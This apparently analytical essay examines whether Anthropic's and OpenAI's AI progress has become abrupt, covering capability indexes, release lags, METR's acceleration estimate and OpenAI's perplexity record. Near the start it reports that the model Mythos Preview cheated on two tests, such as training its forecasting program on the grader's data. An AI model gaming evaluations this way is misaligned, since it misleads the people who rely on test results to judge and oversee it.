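| Test | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up the training of a language model | 16.5× | 34× | 51.9× |
| Forecasting, average squared error (lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.8 | 4.55 |
| Reinforcement learning for a four-legged robot, best score | 19.48 | 20.96 | 30.87 |
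| Writing a compiler, complex tests passed | 69.4% | 65.8% | 77.2% |
| A second internal set of tasks, score | 0.604 | 0.612 | 0.65 |

On the last four tests, Opus 4.6 did slightly better or slightly worse than Opus 4.5, and Mythos Preview then did clearly better. On the first test, progress was steady, with each new model adding about 18 to the speed-up. Mythos Preview also found ways to cheat on two of the tests, such as training its forecasting program on the data that the grader used. Anthropic excluded those runs, so they don't account for the gains.

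### Could the lags explain eight points?

At 15.5 points a year, a rise of eight points takes 6.2 months, but the two models were announced only two months apart. Under the step formula, timing can account for the full rise only if Opus 4.6's lag was 4.2 months longer than Mythos Preview's. For that to be true, Anthropic would have had to finish Opus 4.6 by about 30 September 2025, even if it announced Mythos Preview on the day it finished the model.

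The known dates make it very unlikely that Anthropic finished Opus 4.6 about 18 weeks before releasing it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 is from November 2025, so Anthropic would have had to release the weaker Opus 4.5 about eight weeks after finishing Opus 4.6, and then hold Opus 4.6 back for ten more weeks. The two checkpoints that Apollo Research received in late January also suggest that Opus 4.6 was finished less than two weeks before its release.

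The amount that ordinary progress can explain depends on the dates used:

| Period | Length | Expected rise at 15.5 points a year | Left to explain, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of Opus 4.6 to announcement of Mythos Preview | 61 days | 2.6 | 5.4 |
| Apollo's first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 to announcement of Mythos Preview | 73 days | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Release of Opus 4.6 to release of Fable 5 | 124 days | 5.3 | 2.7 |
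| Period needed for timing to explain everything | 188 days | 8.0 | 0 |

The second row attributes the most to timing, because it uses the longest likely lag for Opus 4.6 and no lag for Mythos Preview. Almost five points still remain after accounting for timing. Any lag for Mythos Preview would leave more, since the two snapshots would be closer together.

Opus 4.6 might also be an unrepresentative baseline, but comparing Mythos Preview with the trend line through all eight earlier models gives much the same result. Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above that line, which rises 13.6 points a year, so it is 5.1 months ahead of the trend. Timing alone could explain this only if the typical lag for Anthropic's earlier models was more than five months longer than Mythos Preview's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the only Claude model with a published training date, probably had a total lag of two to five months.

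The third row of the table shows how the same improvement would have looked to someone who judged Anthropic only by its publicly available models. If Fable 5 was no better than Mythos Preview, two-thirds of the rise would have been expected by June anyway. Withholding Mythos Preview made the improvement in public models look more ordinary. The jump seems so abrupt because Anthropic published the scores in April, two months before it sold a model of that class.

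The dates don't exclude one version of the timing explanation. In January, Opus 4.6 may have been a newly post-trained version of a much older base model. Pretraining of Mythos Preview must have ended before staff began using it on 24 February. If we count from the end of pretraining, steady progress could explain all eight points only if Opus 4.6's base model was finished by about 19 August 2025. That is possible, but the cause of the jump would then be how rarely Anthropic trains a new base model, which produces steps in capability inside the company as well as outside it.

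### A larger class of model

Mythos Preview was probably much larger than Opus 4.6. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd notes that it costs about five times as much to use, which suggests that it is about five times as large. The leak also described the Capybara tier as larger than Opus. Todd considers an unusually large training run one possible explanation for the jump, along with luck.

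Later models fit this explanation fairly well. Opus 4.7 was back near the old trend line. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, dated 28 May, concludes that the model did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. At the old pace, the Opus models would not have reached Mythos Preview's score until about 10 September, so Opus 4.8 was roughly where a smaller class of model would be expected to be. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 also treats Sonnet, Opus and Mythos as separate classes.

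If size was the main cause, the capability was real, but Anthropic's research need not have sped up, because the company had started selling a larger class of model. A chart of its best models' capabilities would jump once and then keep rising at the old rate until Anthropic trained a still larger class.

Anthropic gave a different explanation, attributing the gains it could identify to advances made by its human researchers. The people involved said in interviews with the company that the AI models available at the time had not helped them much. Anthropic kept the details private because rivals could use them, and admitted that this was the part of its case it could least support in public. The two explanations are compatible, since a research advance might have made a larger model worth training.

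Anthropic had a particular reason to ask about AI assistance, because its safety policy sets a threshold at AI that compresses two years of progress into one, and a slope ratio of 1.86 to 4.3 looks close to or beyond that. It concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. It argued, among other things, that the models that could have helped build Mythos Preview were its weaker predecessors, so the change in slope was not evidence of what Mythos Preview itself could contribute to research.

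Another argument was that making individual researchers more productive speeds up the whole company's progress by much less, because experiments also need chips. Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic thought that doubling the pace of progress would take a gain roughly ten times as large, or about fortyfold. If the pace of progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, a fourfold gain speeds up progress only about 1.3 times.

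Anthropic had less AI help while it was building Mythos Preview. Todd reports that in February, the company's researchers gave a median estimate of a twofold gain from Opus 4.6. He doubts even that figure, because an earlier METR study found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI sped them up. He concludes that AI assistance was probably too weak to explain the jump.

### Why another index can show less of a jump

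Some commentators argued that Mythos Preview was close to the trend on the public ECI. Epoch AI had not yet published an official score for the model, so they converted Anthropic's AECI scores to the public scale. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, had Claude do the conversion, and at least one converted score, for Claude 3 Opus, didn't match the public one. The converted scores are based on Anthropic's own data, so they aren't an independent measurement of Mythos Preview.

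It could still be right, because the two trends are based on different models. Anthropic's line runs through its own earlier models, while the trend on the public ECI usually means the best models from any company. On the public index, Opus 4.6 scored just below OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, which had reached 155 in December. If Mythos Preview was eight points better than Opus 4.6 on that scale too, it would score about 163. At 15 points a year, the public frontier should have reached about 160 by 7 April. Mythos Preview would then be about three points above the trend for all companies, compared with almost six above Anthropic's own.

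This is only an illustration, because a point on one index may not equal a point on the other. But three points is well within the uncertainty of most scores, and OpenAI reached 161.7 with GPT-5.5 Pro later the same month. Todd also considers that Anthropic may have been catching up on the ECI, which would make its own step larger than the frontier's.

An index made mostly of Anthropic's internal benchmarks would also exaggerate its progress if Anthropic trains its models harder in the skills those benchmarks measure. That wouldn't explain the cybersecurity results, because Epoch AI built a separate index for that field and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, compared with two or three months for GPT-5.5. The statement that Mythos Preview was on trend, even if true of the average over all skills, would have badly misled a company deciding how to protect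 its computer systems in April 2026.

### What the unreleased models add

By the summer of 2026 there were two plausible accounts of Anthropic's progress. Either Mythos Preview was a single step, after which the company went back to improving at its old pace, or the pace had risen and Mythos Preview was the first clear sign. Both accounts predicted the same scores in April, so only results from later models could show which was right.

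METR's eleven-week investigation, published in November, included such models. Its researchers examined benchmark scores, Anthropic's internal surveys, and its records of training compute and efficiency, and held about 15 interviews with key staff, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors). They estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it, according to the report, as quoted by Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*.

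The Mythos Preview step is too small to produce a ratio of 1.9 by itself. The normal trend is 15.5 points a year, so one extra step of 5.8 points gives a rise of 21.3 points over twelve months, or 1.4 times the normal amount. A straight line fitted through the year's scores can exaggerate a step in the middle of the period, which might bring the ratio to about 1.6. A ratio of 1.9 means a rise of about 29 points, about eight more than the trend and the step provide together.

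The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, which did not include the newest unreleased models, had given a ratio of 1.7. That is close enough to 1.6 to be consistent with the single-step account. Although thezvi always doubted that account, he calls it a valid reading of the public models, but he thinks the unreleased models rule it out.

Adding newer models raised the estimated ratio, which supports him. If Anthropic had returned to its old pace after April, the ratio should have fallen, because a single step counts for less over a longer period. Anthropic had still not released three of the added models when METR reported, so anyone relying on public models would have seen the acceleration late or not at all.

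But the move from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with METR's 95% interval, which runs from 1.5 to 2.8. It is also sensitive to dates. If a chart places released models at their release dates and unreleased ones at the end of training, the unreleased models appear too early by a typical lag, and the line becomes too steep. A mismatch of about six weeks would raise 1.7 to 1.9. Making a steady pace look like 1.9 would take a mismatch of almost 11 months, so dates can't explain all of the acceleration.

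Most of the METR researchers on the project concluded, from the AECI and other evidence, that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The team had expected a smaller speedup because research tends to bring diminishing returns and depends on growing amounts of compute. Some members still disagreed after seeing the evidence.

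They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. This is evidence against the idea that Anthropic sped up just by training larger models, although the company could have trained one unusually large model while its total compute grew at the old rate. Infobae reports METR's very uncertain estimate that about 80% of the current acceleration came from using AI in research. METR also thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's claim that human researchers were behind Mythos Preview could therefore still be right, and AI could have become the main cause only later.

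Staff surveys are weak evidence that AI played a large role. The Indian Express reported that in informal polls in October, employees estimated their speed-up from the newest internal model at about 12 times, double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. By the same relationship under which a fourfold gain speeds up progress 1.3 times, a twelvefold gain would speed it up about 1.6 times. METR gave the polls little weight because people answered them quickly and one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company.

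METR listed several reasons why its estimate might be too high. The AECI consists mostly of tasks that a computer can grade, and models can improve quickly at these without improving as much at work with vague goals. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If its normal pace was 20% higher than METR measured, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to about 1.6.

The estimate could also be too low. METR observed that growth in the AECI has sometimes understated growth in practical effects, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report's opening. Some growth rates had also increased further in recent months. Outsiders can't weigh these points because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

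METR studied only one company, and the best public scores across companies show no matching acceleration. Epoch AI found that public scores accelerated in the spring of 2024, but the best score has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. If every leading company had doubled its pace in October 2025 and released its models promptly, the best public score would have been nearly 13 points higher by September 2026 than the old trend predicts. The steady rise is compatible with METR's finding if Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, or if much of its recent progress was in unreleased models.

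## Can progress inside a laboratory itself be abrupt?

The step formula assumes that capability inside a company rises at a steady rate. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has sped up since October 2025 conflicts with that assumption, but progress can speed up and still be gradual. An abrupt change would be one that the company's own staff noticed between one internal model and the next. OpenAI has published evidence for both gradual and abrupt progress. It forecast parts of GPT-4's performance before it finished training the model, and four years later it described a run of mathematical results that its own researchers found surreal.

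### How OpenAI forecast GPT-4

No company can afford to train its largest model several times over to get the settings right, so engineers try them out on small models and extrapolate. For GPT-4, OpenAI trained a series of models in the same way with at most 1/10,000 of the computing power. It measured each one's final loss, meaning how badly the finished model predicted code from the company's own codebase that it had not trained on. The losses fitted a curve:

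L(C) = aC^b + c

C is the computing power used in training, and OpenAI estimated the constants a, b and c from the small models. Because b is negative, the loss falls as computing power grows, but never below c. Shortly after GPT-4's main training run began, OpenAI used the curve to predict the model's final loss, without using any results from that run, and the prediction was very accurate.

Few people care about loss for its own sake, so OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming tasks in Python. This time the small models had at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's computing power. Averaged over a group of problems, they followed the rule

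−log(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

where α and k are positive constants. OpenAI recorded its predictions before training ended. It had sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty, and its prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate. The others were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. Small models solve such problems so rarely that their success rate is hard to measure, which leaves nothing to extrapolate. The method is therefore weakest on the tasks where a jump would be most striking.

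Some abilities didn't follow a simple trend. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, regardless of whether it paid off. Larger models had been doing worse at this than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Anyone extrapolating from the earlier models would have predicted a poor score.

According to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast partly because they depend on the probability a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose more training raises the probability of the right answer from 20% to 30% and the probability of the most likely wrong answer from 22% to 28%. Both changes are small and smooth, but the model goes from getting the question wrong to getting it right.

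Even where these forecasts work, they describe a smooth rise with computing power, not necessarily over time. A company that follows one large training run with another ten times its size moves a long way along the curve at once.

### OpenAI's internal record

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal measurements of its base models from GPT-3.5 onwards, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). His essay for OpenAI, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, uses log-perplexity, the same kind of loss that the company had forecast for GPT-4.

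A base model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. If the model gave the first token a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8, their negative natural logarithms are 0.69 and 2.08, so the log-perplexity is 1.39. The perplexity is e^1.39, or 4, so the model did as well as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A perfect model would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0.

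The table converts the published values into the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct next token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms. The Microsoft figure comes from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, as quoted by thezvi. It is for a model that Suleyman puts in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with this level |
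|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% | – |
| OpenAI's model for open mathematics problems | About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking mathematical results |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | New capabilities, which he can't name |

The record is far from linear. As thezvi reads the chart, the value differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, then began to fall with GPT-5.3 and kept falling through GPT-6.2 to an internal model beyond it.

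OpenAI's products gained roughly 30 ECI points during the flat years, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 Pro. Most of that improvement doesn't appear in a base model's log-perplexity, because it came from post-training, especially from teaching models to reason before they answer. Pachocki lists this as one of the measure's limits, since reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. Epoch AI puts progress among models that don't reason at only 6 ECI points a year, compared with 14 for the public frontier as a whole.

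So the flat stretch is evidence of slow progress in pretraining, not of slow progress elsewhere. It may explain why Pachocki, according to the newsletter Natural 20 (2026), called the previous two years "surprisingly slow" when he spoke to reporters at the launch of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. By Epoch AI's measure, public capability had been rising almost twice as fast in those years as before. Observers could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about the company's progress depending on whether they tracked the loss or the benchmarks.

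thezvi reads GPT-4.5's score as similar to that of GPT-5.5, which came out 14 months later. If so, OpenAI had a much better base model in the middle of the flat stretch but found it too expensive to keep selling, and part of the fall in early 2026 came from affordable models catching up with GPT-4.5.

### How steep was the fall in 2026?

Pachocki describes a "steep acceleration" in 2026. He attributes most of it to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation, although AI had contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

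The 2026 pace looks less extraordinary next to that of 2022. If GPT-5.2 was still at about 0.91 and GPT-5.6 Sol was at about 0.82, log-perplexity fell by 0.09 in the roughly seven months between their releases, or about 0.013 a month. In 2022, it fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose main training runs ended five to seven and a half months apart, or about 0.011 to 0.016 a month. The comparison mixes release dates with training dates, but it suggests that the three flat years were the unusual part of the record.

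As with METR's estimate for Anthropic, the slope depends on which dates the chart uses. Suppose it shows released models at their release dates and the internal model at the end of its training. If the newest released model finished training five months before the internal one and was released after a two-month lag, the two would appear three months apart instead of five, and the final stretch would look 1.7 times as steep as it should.

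### The mathematics results

For more than a year, OpenAI had been testing its models on unsolved problems in mathematics. Pachocki writes that the company started getting groundbreaking results when it upgraded to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. He and colleagues who had worked in mathematics saw one answer after another, in a single Slack thread, to questions they had long thought about.

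This is the best public evidence of an abrupt change inside a laboratory. The people who saw the change had access to the earlier models and had been running the same kind of test all along, so a release schedule can't have created the impression. But the evidence is one insider's recollection, with no count of the problems each model tried and solved.

One possible cause is that OpenAI finished a large training run. Loss falls continuously during a run, but staff usually work with a finished model and then switch to the next one. If the model before the upgrade was about as good as the base of GPT-5.6 Sol, log-perplexity fell by about 0.06 in a single switch, or three-quarters of the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Testing checkpoints from partway through the run on the same problems would show whether the model had begun to solve them earlier.

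Another possible cause is a new method, which can raise capability without any change in the base model, as reasoning did at OpenAI from 2024. The mathematics model may have had better post-training than its predecessor, or more time to think about each problem. thezvi accepts Pachocki's account of what happened but questions whether the lower log-perplexity caused it, since everything about the models was improving at the same time. To separate the effect of lower log-perplexity from that of better post-training, OpenAI would have to apply the new post-training to the old base model.

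The remaining possibility is that a small, smooth improvement makes a hard task feasible, without a big run or a new method. For example, if a proof has 100 steps and an error in any of them spoils it, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the proof in 0.6% of its attempts. At 98% per step it succeeds in 13% of attempts, and at 99% in 37%.

The rule that OpenAI found for HumanEval has the same effect. Suppose −log(pass rate) for a set of hard problems starts at 7 and halves with every tenfold increase in computing power. The table shows the share of problems a model would solve at least once if the problems were equally hard and each attempt were independent.

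| Computing power | One attempt each | Ten attempts each | 1,000 attempts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09% | 0.9% | 60% |
| 10 | 3% | 26% | Nearly 100% |
| 100 | 17% | 85% | Nearly 100% |
| 1,000 | 42% | 99.5% | Nearly 100% |

Staff who give each model ten attempts at each problem would see the first model solve almost none of them and the third solve most. If they had given the first model 1,000 attempts, they would have seen that it already had the ability. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), which extends OpenAI's rule to repeated attempts, treats the number of attempts as something researchers can adjust to make results more predictable. Using many attempts on open mathematics problems takes a lot of work, because someone has to check every supposed proof.

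A threshold alone would probably not produce an avalanche unless many of the problems were about equally hard for the model. Otherwise the model would have solved the easier ones first, months apart. A large improvement in the base model that crossed the threshold for many problems at once fits Pachocki's description better than either cause alone.

Other AI skills at OpenAI seem to have improved less dramatically. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the share of research tasks its coding agents completed rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. These are large gains, but the agents still failed at most such tasks in October, and their success rate ranged from 79% at monitoring training runs to 25% at writing code for running models. With figures for only two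 dates, we can't tell whether the rise was smooth.

Pachocki thinks deep learning could have a similar moment, with an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. The rate of internal progress, r, would then jump, which is a bigger change than a jump in one skill. He points out that deep learning research relies more on experiments than mathematics does, and the need for chips to run them should slow these advances.

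### Doubts about the measure

OpenAI measures log-perplexity on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. OpenAI admits that the snapshot is small, but all the models face the same text, so much of the luck in choosing it cancels out when one model is compared with another. The comparison would still be biased if OpenAI put more code into the training of its 2026 models, because their scores would improve by more than their general ability did. Pachocki concedes that code is a poor guide to the abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they trained on, and says he published this series because the company relies on it most.

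Another concern, reported by thezvi, is that the chart may not correct for a change in tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI used cl100k for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and changed to o200k with GPT-4o. Log-perplexity is an average per token. If the new tokenizer cuts the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token carries more information and is harder to predict. A real improvement from 0.91 to 0.865 would then appear as no improvement.

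The tokenizer could therefore have hidden some progress in the flat years, but it can't explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed it again. Suleyman suggests reporting bits per byte in future. This measure divides the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, so it doesn't depend on how a tokenizer splits the text.

According to thezvi, the philosopher Toby Ord has a broader worry that the whole shape of the graph could be an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but doesn't rule it out. A second series, on ordinary prose and with one tokenizer throughout, would be a good check. If it also stayed flat until late 2025 and then fell, Ord's explanation would be much less likely.

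Comparisons between companies are even harder because developers use different test sets, training data and tokenizers. Microsoft could place MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's scale only because it had permission to use OpenAI's test set and already used the same tokenizer. Even within one company, a good score has limited meaning. The trade news site PYMNTS cites Google DeepMind researchers who point out that low perplexity doesn't prove a model is accurate.

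Besides the problem of comparison and the failure to register reasoning, Pachocki lists two other limits of perplexity as a measure. Low perplexity isn't useful in itself, and matters because new abilities tend to follow from it. He also writes that it was not clear in advance that these particular abilities would appear at these particular perplexity values. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom thezvi quotes, made the stronger claim that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which values. A company can therefore forecast its next model's loss closely without knowing what the model will be able to do.

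The other limit is that the floor, the constant c in the forecasting formula, is unknown. Some of what comes next in any text is unpredictable even in principle, so log-perplexity can't reach zero. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 covered a quarter of the distance to the floor if the floor is 0.3, and almost half if it is 0.6. Pachocki expects smaller improvements on the chart to bring larger leaps in intelligence near the floor, so equal distances on the chart need not represent equal progress.

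### When surprise is not evidence of a jump

Staff can also be surprised when no model has changed. OpenAI's employees already knew GPT-3.5 well when they turned it into ChatGPT, but many misjudged the public's interest and expected little of the launch. According to Fast Company's *Sam Altman offers clues about where OpenAI is headed*, Altman later recalled colleagues telling him, "It's a bad decision. It's not ready." He had noticed that software developers enjoyed talking to the model, but he described the growth that followed as unlike anything the company had seen.

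Buck and Anders recall that DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, was much better than most people expected, including employees of American AI companies. Those employees' surprise depended on what they knew about DeepSeek, so it doesn't show whether DeepSeek's own progress was sudden. The mathematics results are stronger evidence of sudden progress because OpenAI's staff were surprised by their own model on a test they had already been using.

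### A test for sorting apparent jumps

Suppose a company's new public model scores 14 ECI points higher than its last one, which came out six months earlier. If its public models had been gaining 1.25 points a month, that trend accounts for 7.5 of the 14 points and leaves 6.5 unexplained.

Dating the snapshots shows how much of the gain steady research can explain. If the releases are six months apart and the release lag fell from five months to three, the snapshots are eight months apart, and steady research accounts for 10 points of the gain. The remaining four points are meaningful only if they exceed the error in the two scores, which for recent models can easily be several points.

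Then fill in the versions that the company didn't release. The same 14 points could have built up in very different ways:

| Months after the old snapshot | Gain if progress was even | Gain if progress was abrupt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (unreleased) | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 (unreleased) | 7 | 5 |
| 6 (unreleased) | 10.5 | 7.5 |
| 8 (released) | 14 | 14 |

Comparing these gains with the company's internal trend from before the old snapshot shows whether research sped up. In the even case, internal models improved by 1.75 points a month. If they had been doing so for years, the pace did not change, and the public trend of 1.25 understated progress because the lag had changed earlier or because the company had been selling weaker versions. If the earlier internal rate was 1.25, research sped up by 40%, and a forecaster should treat the four remaining points as a real change of pace.

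In the abrupt case, scores rose at their old rate for six months and then gained 6.5 points in the next two. The company's records should show whether it had finished a larger base model or introduced a new method. If neither happened, the benchmarks may contain many tasks of similar difficulty that the model learned at about the same time. In that case, a measure that gives partial credit or uses many attempts would show a smoother rise.

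The four extra points in the abrupt case are also real progress that release timing can't explain, but they don't yet show that progress has become faster. If the next versions gain 2.5 points every two months, as before, the extra points were a one-time gain and the rate hasn't changed. If they keep gaining more than that, the rate has increased too, and the forecast for the following year should reflect it.

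## What can outside observers infer, and what would they need to see?

A company could settle most arguments about an apparent jump by publishing the dates and scores of its internal versions. Companies rarely do this, so outsiders have to use the little public information available to estimate how far ahead the private models are.

### Estimating the hidden gap

If capability inside a company rises at a steady rate r, the hidden gap depends on the age of the latest public model, counting from its snapshot:

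hidden gap = r × (release lag + time since release)

If a company's models improve by 15 ECI points a year, a public model whose snapshot is 2.5 months old is about 3 points behind the company's best internal model. If research is moving twice as fast, the gap is about 6 points.

OpenAI's position on 16 November 2026, the day before it released GPT-6.2 Astra, shows how much the estimate can vary. Its leading public model, GPT-6 Astra, had been out for 74 days. At 15 points a year, that implies a gap of 3 points even with no release lag. If the lag was between two weeks and the 117 days that separated o3's announcement from its release, the snapshot was between 88 and 191 days old, and the gap was between 3.6 and 7.8 points. At twice the rate, the gap was between 7 and 16 points.

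The rate of progress is at least as uncertain as the lag. The Indian Express reported that METR estimated Anthropic's rate at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The table applies those multiples to 15 ECI points a year, but this is only a rough guide because METR measured the speed-up on Anthropic's own index.

| Age of the public snapshot | Old rate (15 a year) | 1.5 times | 1.9 times | 2.8 times |
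|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| 2.5 months | 3.1 | 4.7 | 5.9 | 8.8 |
| 5 months | 6.3 | 9.4 | 11.9 | 17.5 |

On release day, the snapshot's age equals the lag, so an outsider who doesn't know the lag knows almost nothing about the gap. Months later, most of the snapshot's age is the known time since release, and the rate becomes the larger source of uncertainty.

Outsiders usually calculate the rate from public models, which can't reflect a speed-up that came after their snapshots were taken. The estimate will therefore be too low when the gap is growing fastest.

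The formula also assumes smooth progress, which Anthropic's record in April 2026 contradicts. On 6 April its best public model was Claude Opus 4.6, and the last checkpoint that outside testers are known to have received was 70 days old. At the company's earlier pace of 15.5 points a year on its own index, the formula gives a hidden gap of 3 points. The next day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was about 8 points ahead. An outsider should therefore treat the formula's result as a typical gap, not a maximum. If the company sells a weaker version than the best one it had at the time, the outsider should also add the difference between them.

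A release gives observers a check that doesn't require estimating a rate or a lag. Just before the release, the company already had the new model, so the hidden gap was at least as large as the improvement the public saw. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 3.16 points higher than OpenAI's previous best public model, so apart from errors in the scores, OpenAI's internal lead over its own products was at least that large in April 2026. Each of a company's past improvements likewise gives a minimum for the gap just before that release.

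### Which date goes on the chart?

Trend charts usually plot models by release date, and METR's forecasts from its time-horizon data are also for release dates. Pistillo quotes one that gives an 80% interval of late 2028 to early 2031 for the "release date" of an AI that can do month-long software tasks. The developer would have that AI earlier, by the length of the release lag.

As the step formula implies, if the lag between snapshot and release is constant, plotting models by snapshot date instead of release date shifts the trend line earlier without changing its slope. Forecasters can use release dates to estimate when the public will get a capability, and subtract the lag to estimate when a company will have it.

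If the lag shrinks by one month every year, a public trend of 15 points a year corresponds to 13.8 inside the company.

Lags that vary at random, without getting longer or shorter overall, also distort a fitted line. They scatter the points sideways, which makes the line too flat:

fitted slope = r × V(snapshot dates) ÷ [V(snapshot dates) + V(lags)]

V is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If a company's snapshots are spread evenly over one year and its lags have a standard deviation of two months, the fitted slope is three-quarters of the true one, so a true gain of 15 points a year appears as about 11. With three years of data, the same variation in lags lowers it only to 14.5. A trend fitted to a single year of releases can therefore easily miss a moderate speed-up.

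A chart that plots released models at their release dates and unreleased models at the end of training places the unreleased ones too early relative to the others. For Anthropic's Model 2, the error is more than three months. The safest method is to use snapshot dates for every model. Where those are missing, a chart should at least mark the unreleased models so that readers can fit the trend with and without them. The chart that thezvi discusses does this by showing Anthropic's internal models in orange.

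The choice of date matters most over short periods. *Over eight months of progress in two* counts the two months from the release of Opus 4.6 to the announcement of Mythos Preview, so the eight-point gain becomes a rate of 48 points a year. If Claude Fable 5 was no better than Mythos Preview, counting to Fable 5's public release instead halves the rate to 24 points a year.

### Clues before a release

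The best evidence comes from testers who have access to unreleased models but don't work for the company that made them. The fullest example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the November report. It gives the months in which three private models finished training and an estimate of the pace. METR takes no payment for this work, though ETV Bharat notes that the companies give it access and free use of their models. The main bias is in which companies get examined. Testers see only what a company agrees to show them, and a company with an alarming private model has less reason to invite them. Ordinary testing before a launch is less helpful because the results tend to come out with the model or later.

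Outsiders can also learn from the scores a company publishes for its own unreleased models. Anthropic included results for Model 2 in its August 2026 risk report. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5 scored lower than Mythos Preview despite being newer, so a single test like this is a rough guide to general progress. Still, outsiders had a score for a model they couldn't use, three months before METR's report.

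The August report also helps date Model 2, because it covers events up to 15 July. If Anthropic had finished the model by then, it was between 113 and 127 days old when METR published its findings, which raises the minimum from 97 days. But the score could have come from an earlier checkpoint, in which case the minimum is still 97 days.

The company decides which test results to publish, and its motives conflict. High scores attract customers and investors, but in a document about risk, the company also wants to show that the danger is under control.

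System cards that mention internal use usually come out on release day, so they are more useful for learning about past lags than for detecting new models. Pistillo quotes Anthropic's statement that it used versions of Claude Opus 4.7 "substantially internally before deploying it". Readers can't learn from this statement when that use began or how good those versions were. System cards also leave out models that a company never announces.

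Staff statements can come earlier, and employees know more than any tester does, but what they say is hard to quantify. Someone who says the next model is astonishing may be comparing it with last month's internal model or with the public one. Staff may also own shares, and those who speak publicly are likely to be more excited or more worried than their quieter colleagues. thezvi points out that insiders had been warning for some time that what they knew was grim, so another warning adds little unless it comes with a date or a measurement.

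Leaks are the weakest evidence about the size of a gap, although they can be good evidence that a model exists. The leak about Mythos Preview came no more than about two weeks before the announcement and didn't give outsiders a reliable score. People are more likely to leak a dramatic result than a dull one, and a reporter's anonymous sources may all have heard the same story from one colleague.

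Tests of released models can't detect a private one, but they keep the public trend up to date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, two weeks after METR's report on Anthropic. They add in the full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". If so, estimates of the hidden gap will get worse even without more secrecy from companies, because the rate r used in those estimates comes from such measurements.

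### What late information costs

A forecaster who assumes 15 points a year when the true rate is 30 will be 7.5 points too low after six months. thezvi reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's November estimate of the overall pace at Anthropic was much higher, although the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. In thezvi's view, anyone shocked by that estimate had misread evidence that was already public, such as the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more six weeks earlier. Better disclosure would not have helped forecasters who ignored the evidence already available.

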